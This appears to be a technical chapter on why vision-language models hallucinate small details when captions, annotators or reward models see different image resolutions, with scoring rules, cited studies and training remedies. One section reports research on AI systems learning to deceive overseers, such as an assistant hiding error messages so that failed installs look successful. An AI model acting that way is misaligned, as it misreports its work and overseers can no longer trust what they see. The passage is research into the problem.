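The fourth instruction prevents annotators from treating every invisible object as absent. A car in the aerial photo would be 20 pixels across, so a patch of plain asphalt contradicts the claim that a car is parked there. But each pixel covers 9 centimetres of ground, so the same patch can't contradict a claim that someone dropped a coin there. The correct label for the coin is "cannot tell", and if the model said there was one, its claim is unsupported.

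The team then decides which labels count as hallucinations. Under the SHEEP definition, an unhedged claim labelled "cannot tell" is a hallucination. Another team might count only contradicted claims. If the dataset stores the original labels, anyone can calculate both rates later. For example, if 100 unhedged claims include 80 supported, 8 contradicted and 12 labelled "cannot tell", the hallucination rate is 20% by the first definition and 8% by the second.

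Automatic detectors could help select claims for a closer look. Ehsan and colleagues had five models search for hallucinations in the same answers. On average, 0.11 annotators had marked a character that no model flagged, compared with 2.07 for a character that all five flagged. Disagreement between models may indicate that people would disagree too. But these detectors also have resolution limits. Athar and colleagues shrank images to 448 by 448 pixels to save memory when they trained one of their models, and they warn that this may remove details needed for reading and counting. At that size, the car in the aerial photo would be about one pixel wide.

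### Hedges and partly visible claims

Annotators should judge a hedged claim as the weaker claim it is. "There is what looks like a white car" is supported if the image shows a pale shape about the size and proportions of a car, even if it might be a skip. It is contradicted if the shape is clearly a red van or the space is clearly empty. If the pixels are too poor to show even a pale shape, the label is "cannot tell". This rule encourages hedging when a detail is unclear, but adding "possibly" to an invented detail doesn't make it supported.

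Annotators should also apply the weaker standard only to the part of a description that the hedge covers. "What looks like a white car" hedges the whole description, "a car that looks white" hedges only the colour, and "a white vehicle, possibly a car" hedges only the type of vehicle.

A model could avoid errors by hedging everything, so the team should also report how many claims are hedged and how many of those are true. If 95% of the claims that begin with "possibly" are true, the model is hedging too much, and users can't tell which hedged claims are really doubtful.

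When only part of a description is visible, each part gets its own label. If the car is clear but glare hides its colour, "car" is supported and "white" is "cannot tell". If a pale patch has no recognisable outline, "something white" is supported but "car" isn't. If a van is visible but its sign is blurred, "van" is supported and "TAXI" is "cannot tell". When the object is contradicted, the annotator should skip its colour so that one invented car doesn't count as two errors.

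If a project needs a single label for each sentence, one contradicted part makes the sentence contradicted. If no part is contradicted but at least one is "cannot tell", the sentence is "cannot tell". The separate labels should stay in the file, because a sentence about a clearly visible car whose colour is uncertain contains more correct information than one about an unreadable smear.

### When saying "cannot tell" should pay

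A model that answers questions about small details will guess if guessing earns more points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points, and "cannot tell" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)(-c)=p-c(1-p).$$

This is greater than 0 only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if $c=1$, and more than 75% likely if $c=3$. If it gives "white car" a probability of 60%, answering is worth 0.2 points on average with $c=1$ and −0.6 with $c=3$.

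Many benchmarks count "cannot tell" as wrong. Abstaining then costs $c$ as well, and answering is better whenever

$$p-c(1-p)>-c,\quad\text{or}\quad p(1+c)>0.$$

This is true for any $p$ above zero, however large the penalty. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting doubt.

The table applies these rules to three invented models. Each answers 100 questions, 70 of them about details that are clear in its input. On the other 30, the first model guesses and gets 12 right, while the second and third answer "can't tell". The third also answers "can't tell" on 30 of the questions about clear details.

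| Model | Right | Wrong | Cannot tell | Score if "cannot tell" is wrong (% right) | Score with $c=1$ | Score with $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 82 | 18 | 0 | 82 | 64 | 28 |
| Admits doubt | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Too cautious | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The guessing model ranks first if the team counts only right answers, and last with a penalty of $c=3$. The penalty should reflect how much harm a false claim does compared with a missing answer. Someone browsing holiday photos may prefer $c=1$. Someone searching aerial photos for a missing person may want an even smaller penalty, because they may mind a missed sighting more than a false one.

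To make a model answer only when its probability of being correct is above a chosen threshold $t$, the team can set the penalty for a wrong answer to $c=t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 95% requires a penalty of 19 points, which makes the score very sensitive to wrong labels. If 1.7% of the reference labels are wrong, as among POPE's "no" answers, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 0.66 points per question instead of 1. With $c=3$, it scores 0.93.

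Hedged answers can gain and lose fewer points than plain assertions. With $c=3$ for plain assertions, a hedged answer might earn half a point if it is right and lose half a point if it is wrong. The best choice is then "cannot tell" when $p$ is below 50%, a hedge when it is between 50% and 83%, and a plain assertion when it is above 83%. If a model assigns a 90% probability to the object being a car and 70% to it being white, its best answer is "a car, possibly white".

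Some questions can't be answered even from the original file, so "cannot tell" is the correct response. If a team gives a full point for it in these cases, a model needs more confidence to justify answering. Suppose a wrong answer is penalized by $c$ points and the model assigns probability $q$ to a question being of this kind. Answering then has the higher expected score only if the model's answer has a probability above $(q+c)/(1+c)$ of being correct. With $c=1$ and $q=0.2$, this threshold rises from 50% to 60%.

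These thresholds work only if the model is told the penalty and estimates its own accuracy realistically. The prompt should therefore state how the team will score the answers. Even then, a model that is 95% confident in its wrong guesses will answer under either penalty. Gemini's stated confidence in Vohra and Xu's tests suggests that such overconfidence can happen.

Annotators face the same incentives. Many projects check annotators' work with items whose correct labels are already known, and if all of these items have definite answers, "cannot tell" always looks like a mistake. A team can correct this by including some photos of known cars, shrunk until each car spans only one pixel, and accepting "cannot tell" as the right label.

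## What mismatched labels teach a model

Even accurate captions and labels can teach a model bad habits if the people who made them saw more or less detail in the image than the model receives. When caption writers saw more, the model can learn to name things it can't see. It can also learn to leave out things it described correctly if the annotators saw less.

### Captions with more detail than the model can see

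Developers typically teach a vision-language model to describe images by giving it captioned images and adjusting it to make each next word of the caption more likely. Suppose a caption writer looks at a full-resolution aerial photo of a parking lot and mentions a white car, but the car covers only about one pixel in the model's copy. Training still makes the words "white car" more likely. Since the car is practically missing from the input, the model can only learn to predict those words from the parking lot and the earlier part of the caption.

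*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found captions like this in the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. GPT-4 wrote the captions from lists of objects that people had marked in everyday photos. It didn't add objects of its own, but some of the listed objects were hard even for people to make out because they were small, partly hidden or in low-resolution photos.

The researchers then had a version of LLaVA describe 100 photos in detail at three input resolutions. GPT-4 extracted the objects from each description and compared them with a list of what was in the photo.

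| Input, pixels per side | Mentioned objects that were hallucinated | Descriptions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 21.7% | 79% |
| 224 | 19.3% | 74% |
| 336 | 16.0% | 64% |

The descriptions had about 110 words and nine objects at every resolution, so the model didn't improve simply by mentioning less. The paper gives exactly the same figures for the first row and for a smaller model at 224 pixels, so one of the two may be a copying error. The fall from 19.3% to 16.0% doesn't depend on the first row.

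A larger problem is that resolution also matters when the model answers, so a sharper image would probably reduce mistakes even if the captions had taught the model nothing bad. Another of the paper's experiments addresses training more directly. Zhai and colleagues used an object detector to check the objects named in the captions, put brackets around those it couldn't find, and trained LLaVA on the result. In the model's own descriptions, 63.9% of the objects in brackets were hallucinated, compared with 17.1% of those outside. The model had therefore learned to separate many of its guesses from what it could see, a distinction that ordinary captions don't mark.

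Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. They write that hallucination fell significantly when they raised the input to 448 by 448 pixels, even though some training captions contained errors. They think a model can tolerate a few wrong captions but "learns to hallucinate" when enough of them describe details beyond its resolution. They don't report a hallucination rate for descriptions, and the larger input raised the score on POPE, the yes-or-no benchmark, by half a point or less. *Less is More* (2024) adds that overly detailed captions make a model less likely to end its answer, so it keeps writing after it has described everything it can perceive.

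### Newer evidence

The image encoder may not be the main problem. *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (Oh and Hwang, 2025) tested how often CLIP, an image encoder that LLaVA uses, could identify the one caption without a hallucination among several for the same photo. The usual method, which compares the image with each whole caption, was correct for 22.6% of a set of everyday photos. Also comparing the image with each noun separately raised this to 62.2%, with no change to the encoder. The encoder's output therefore contained more evidence about the objects than the usual method used.

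This is a good reason not to blame every invented object on poor vision. But it has little bearing on details that disappear before the image reaches the encoder. Further training still raised the score to 84% or more, so the unmodified encoder wasn't sufficient either.

In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) give a small demonstration of how a model relies more on context as an object shrinks. They made three versions of a picture with a car of decreasing size and measured a model's score for the word "car". The score fell almost in proportion to the car's area. When they began the description with "On the road," instead of "In this picture," the score rose sharply for the smallest car, and it also rose when the image was blank.

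Current models guess from context too. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a 45-megapixel photo of a woman holding up a smartphone and edited copies so that she held a calculator or a TV remote. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna received one-megapixel copies without a zoom tool, and both answered "smartphone" for all three versions. The multiple-choice questions gave them little room to express doubt, so a guess was probably the best available answer. The result also can't show where the habit came from, because any model trained on text about people holding up phones could make the same guess, whatever captions its developers used. The evidence that overly detailed captions cause hallucinations still comes mostly from older, smaller models.

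### What copying a better-informed teacher produces

There is a general reason to expect the problem, and it doesn't depend on how a particular model works. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, study a student that learns by copying a teacher who has more information. Write $s$ for the full situation, which the teacher sees, and $o=f(s)$ for the part that the student sees. If the student copies as well as it possibly can, it learns

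$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\right],$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. In other words, the student reproduces the average of what the teacher does in all the situations that look the same to the student.

For captions, the teacher is a writer with the original file and the student is the model with its smaller copy. Suppose the copy has lost the colour of a small car, and that 60% of such cars are white, 25% grey and 15% red. The writers can see the colour and always state it. The model learns to write "white" with a probability of 60%, "grey" 25% and "red" 15%. If it chooses words with these probabilities, it is right only

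$$0.60^2+0.25^2+0.15^2=44.5\%$$

of the time. If it always chooses the likeliest word, it writes "white" every time and is right 60% of the time. In neither case does it write that the colour is unclear, because the writers never had a reason to. More captions of the same kind only make its estimate of the 60% more precise.

An example from Weihs and colleagues shows why the missing option matters. An agent must choose among four doors. The first earns 1 point but needs a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. One of the other three earns 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each, but only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that earns 2 points, so it never demonstrates the code. A student that copies the teacher picks one of those three doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. Admitting that a detail is unclear is like opening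 the first door, because it is a safe choice that a well-informed teacher never has to make.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a further mistake that can follow the guess. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, because the chosen box always did in the records.

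The same could happen with the car. The people who wrote the training captions could see the car's colour, so the word "white" was strong evidence that the car was white. When the model writes "white" as a guess, the word adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 60%. But a model that treats its own words like those of the caption writers will continue as if the car were certainly white, and may add that the white roof is reflecting the sun. If the guess is wrong, an annotator then finds two or three false claims that all come from it.

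### When annotators see less than the model, or more

Feedback on the model's own answers could correct these habits, since the labels then apply to what the model wrote. But it works only if the annotators had a suitable view. Suppose a claim earns +1 if an annotator approves it, −1 if the annotator marks it as a hallucination, and 0 if the model leaves it out. Training makes the model more likely to do whatever earns more on average. (The numbers in these examples are invented.)

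In the first case, the model zooms in on small cars and describes them correctly 90% of the time. The annotators use the default view. They miss half of the true details and mark them as hallucinations, along with all the false ones. They therefore approve $0.9\times 0.5=45\%$ of the claims, and the expected reward is

$$0.45-0.55=-0.1.$$

Leaving the cars out scores 0, so the model learns to stop mentioning them. Of the claims the annotators marked as hallucinations, 45 of 55 (82%) were true. More generally, if the model is right with probability $a$ and annotators miss a share $m$ of its true claims, mentioning a detail scores better on average than leaving it out only if $a(1-m)>0.5$. If the model is right 90% of the time, a miss rate above 44% is enough to teach it to leave the detail out.

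In the second case, the model can't see the colour at all, but 60% of such cars are white. The annotators check every claim at full zoom and make no mistakes. The guess "white" earns

$$0.6-0.4=+0.2,$$

which is better than leaving the colour out. The model learns to guess from labels that are all correct.

The table also lists the other combinations. In the last row, annotators see exactly what the model received, including any crops, and mark unsupported claims as hallucinations.

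| What the annotators see | Model zoomed in, right 90% of the time | Model guesses "white", right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Default view, missing half of the true details | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Original file at full zoom | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| The model's own input | +0.8 | −1 |

Only the last row rewards the first model for describing what it saw and also discourages the second from guessing. A larger penalty for hallucinations doesn't do both. Raising it from 1 to 2 would reduce the reward for guessing at full zoom to −0.2, but it would also lower the accurate model's reward in the default view from −0.1 to −0.65.

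Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result about annotators who see less than the model. They assume annotators judge an outcome by what they believe happened, based on the part they observed. Even with unlimited feedback, training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the annotators, which may not be the best behaviour. In one example, an AI assistant that installs software learns to hide error messages because the user takes a screen without errors as a sign of success.

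Lang and colleagues show that such a model will make its results look better than they are, make them worse in order to give a good impression, or both. Leaving out correctly described cars fits the second case, since the answer becomes less useful but looks more accurate on the annotator's screen. Their theory doesn't cover annotators who see more than the model, and they tested it on small artificial problems, not on image descriptions.

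### When the reward model gets a smaller image

If a team trains a reward model on the annotators' labels, it adds another viewer, which may receive yet another version of the image.

Suppose annotators label claims about car colours correctly at full zoom, but the reward model receives a copy in which the colours are lost. The averaging argument applies to it as well. The best it can do is to predict the average label for each colour, whatever the car looks like:

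| Claim | Share of cars for which it is true | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| "white car" | 60% | +0.2 |
| "grey car" | 25% | −0.5 |
| "red car" | 15% | −0.7 |

Suppose the model being trained can zoom in and sees that a car is red. The correct answer scores −0.7 and the false answer "white car" scores +0.2, so training teaches the model to ignore what it saw. A team that uses the reward model only to pick the best of 64 answers would have the same problem, because it would keep the "white car" answer.

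Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this mismatch, so we don't know how much harm it does in practice. A team can check its reward model by recolouring a few small cars in an image and scoring the same claim for each version. If the score for "red car" hardly changes when the car turns red, the reward model can't judge that detail. Where the right answer is already known, a team can avoid the problem by scoring answers against it. Lin and colleagues did this when training the models in *ViRA*, using GPT-4o to compare open answers with a reference answer.

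### Matching the resolutions

The most direct remedy is to give labelers and the model the same view of each image. Weihs and colleagues trained students with different ranges of vision on a search task in a simple grid world. Each student learned best from the teachers whose range was closest to its own, even when other teachers could see more. This supports the principle, but a grid world can't show how much hallucinations would fall if captions were matched to what the model can see.

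A team can fix the mismatch by raising the model's image resolution or by having people write captions from the model's lower-resolution copy. Raising the resolution takes more computing time. Moving from 224 to 336 pixels per side roughly doubled the training time of LLaVA-1.5, and keeping small cars recognisable in a whole aerial photo would take far more. Writing captions from the model's copy costs nothing extra, but the captions will lack detail that a later model could have used. The team can keep that detail by having writers describe the small copy first and then add details from the original in a separate field.

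For feedback, matching means showing annotators the crops that the model received and passing the same crops to the reward model. A team that already has labels from the default view can use the page's zoom log to find hallucination labels on small details that the annotator never enlarged, and leave those labels out of training. Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that accounting for what people could see improved the result. They also prove that feedback sometimes can't identify the right reward even when the annotators' view is known exactly. For example, if annotators can't see any of the small cars, a model can't learn from their labels which claims about the cars were true.

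### Removing or marking what the model can't see

An easier option is to keep the images and change the captions. A team could calculate each object's pixels on target in the model input and remove claims about objects below a chosen size, but this requires a box around each object. None of the studies here filtered captions by size alone, though some used related methods.

Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested a model on each caption detail before training it. They turned detailed human-written captions into questions and had the model answer each question several times. If it was wrong more than 20% of the time, Gemini rewrote the caption without that detail, for instance changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". They trained one copy of LLaVA-7B on the original captions and another on the edited ones. Three people checked each claim in the trained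 models' descriptions against the image.

| Training captions | Claims contradicted by the image | True details mentioned | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.4% | 48.1% | 109 |
| Edited | 17.1% | 31.8% | 55 |

The share of false claims fell by about half, but the descriptions became half as long and left out a third of the true details they had included before. These judgements cover only 20 images per model.

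Yanuka and colleagues removed details from training captions when the model couldn't answer questions about them, and contradicted claims fell from 47.2% to 33.7% by an automatic measure. Removing random details worked nearly as well, lowering the rate to 34.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training on shorter captions, with the choice of details adding only about one percentage point. This result is weak support for the idea that unseen details in particular cause hallucinations.

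The details a filter removes also depend on the model. Yanuka and colleagues tested three models and found that only about half of the details a model couldn't answer questions about were the same for all three. Dropping whole captions is simpler, but the evidence for it is weak. When Oh and Hwang removed the 30% of captions that matched their images worst, according to a noun-based score, accuracy on POPE rose from 50.6% to 55.5%. Removing other shares of the captions left accuracy between 50% and 52%, and a model can get 50% by always answering "yes", since that is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions.

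Marking doubtful details may be better than deleting them. With Zhai and colleagues' brackets, LLaVA still mentioned objects it was unsure about, and users could see which ones they were. Weihs and colleagues propose another compromise, in which the student copies the teacher only where it can predict the teacher's choice from its own view, and learns from rewards elsewhere. A captioning model trained this way would copy what the writers say about large objects and learn from feedback how to handle small ones. Weihs and colleagues tested the method on games and simulated navigation, so its value for captions is a guess.

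### Rewarding "cannot tell"

In the example with full zoom, any reward for "cannot tell" between 0.2 and 0.8 would exceed the average reward for guessing, but not the average reward for a claim about a car that the model can see. The right value depends on how often guesses succeed, so a reward that works for car colours may be too low for an object that is almost always the same colour.

Sometimes an instruction, without further training, is enough to make a model decline questions it can't answer. Liu and colleagues never trained LLaVA-1.5 on VizWiz, a collection of questions from blind people. When they added an instruction to answer "Unanswerable" if the image didn't contain enough information, the model recognised 67.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 11.1%. This figure doesn't show how often the model also answered "Unanswerable" to questions it could have answered.

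Some researchers cover the relevant part of an image and reward the model for declining to answer. Lin and colleagues object that a covered image has no answer to read, so the method can't check whether the model's answer changes with the evidence. A model might also learn to recognise the cover. For small details, shrinking the photo until a car is one pixel wide would better match the real situation, as long as the training also includes sharp copies in which "cannot tell" is the wrong answer.

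### Training a model to zoom before it answers

A model that can zoom can check a detail instead of guessing or declining to answer. But rewarding only correct answers doesn't favour zooming if a guess is right just as often and takes less effort. Rewarding zooming directly can also fail. DeepEyes, an open model whose training included such a reward, zoomed in on the TV remote in the edited photo but said the crop confirmed that it was a smartphone. When Lin and colleagues gave it the same crop in a new conversation, it correctly answered "TV remote".

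They therefore trained models on sets of edited photos that differ in one small object, each version with a different right answer. For the white car, a team could make one copy with a grey car and another with a red one. With rewards of +1 and −1, always answering "white" would then earn an average of $(1-1-1)/3=-0.33$ instead of +0.2. This discourages guessing without anyone having to work out what the model could see.

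The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on 762 such sets. A set counts as solved only if the model answers all three versions correctly. A model that never looks at the object can solve at most one set in 27 on average. The columns give the largest image or crop the model could receive.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 megapixels | 1 megapixel | 16.8 megapixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zoom tool | 0.9% | 2.2% | 12.2% |
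| Zoom tool, no further training | 21.1% | 26.2% | 34.6% |
| Trained, each version rewarded separately | 44.0% | 50.2% | 59.3% |
| Trained, extra reward for solving the whole set | 38.7% | 46.9% | 63.3% |

Training improved results far more than the zoom tool alone did. The reward for whole sets helped at the highest resolution but did worse than a standard method at the two lowest. On 78 sets of unedited photos the researchers took, the standard method did better at every resolution except the highest. The choice of training photos may therefore matter more than the exact reward. Claude Haiku 5.5 with the same zoom tool solved 41.7% to 63.3% of the edited sets at its maximum resolution, depending on how long it was allowed to reason.

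Zooming uses more tokens, though a trained model can save some by starting from a small image. At the highest resolution, Qwen used about 49,000 tokens per set without the zoom tool and 147,000 after training. At half a megapixel, the trained model used only 12,000 and still solved three times as many sets as the original model did at the highest resolution without zooming.

Training on small images can also make zooming necessary. *Starve to Perceive* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) limited every view during training to about a sixth of the photo's visual tokens, but took crops from the original. This halved the training time, but the average score on tests of detail was almost the same as with ordinary training (64.59 compared with 64.48). In *VisionThink* (2025), the model first gets a shrunken image and can request a larger one. Training collapsed both when the researchers penalised every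 request and when they penalised none, presumably because the model then had no incentive to distinguish easy questions from hard ones.
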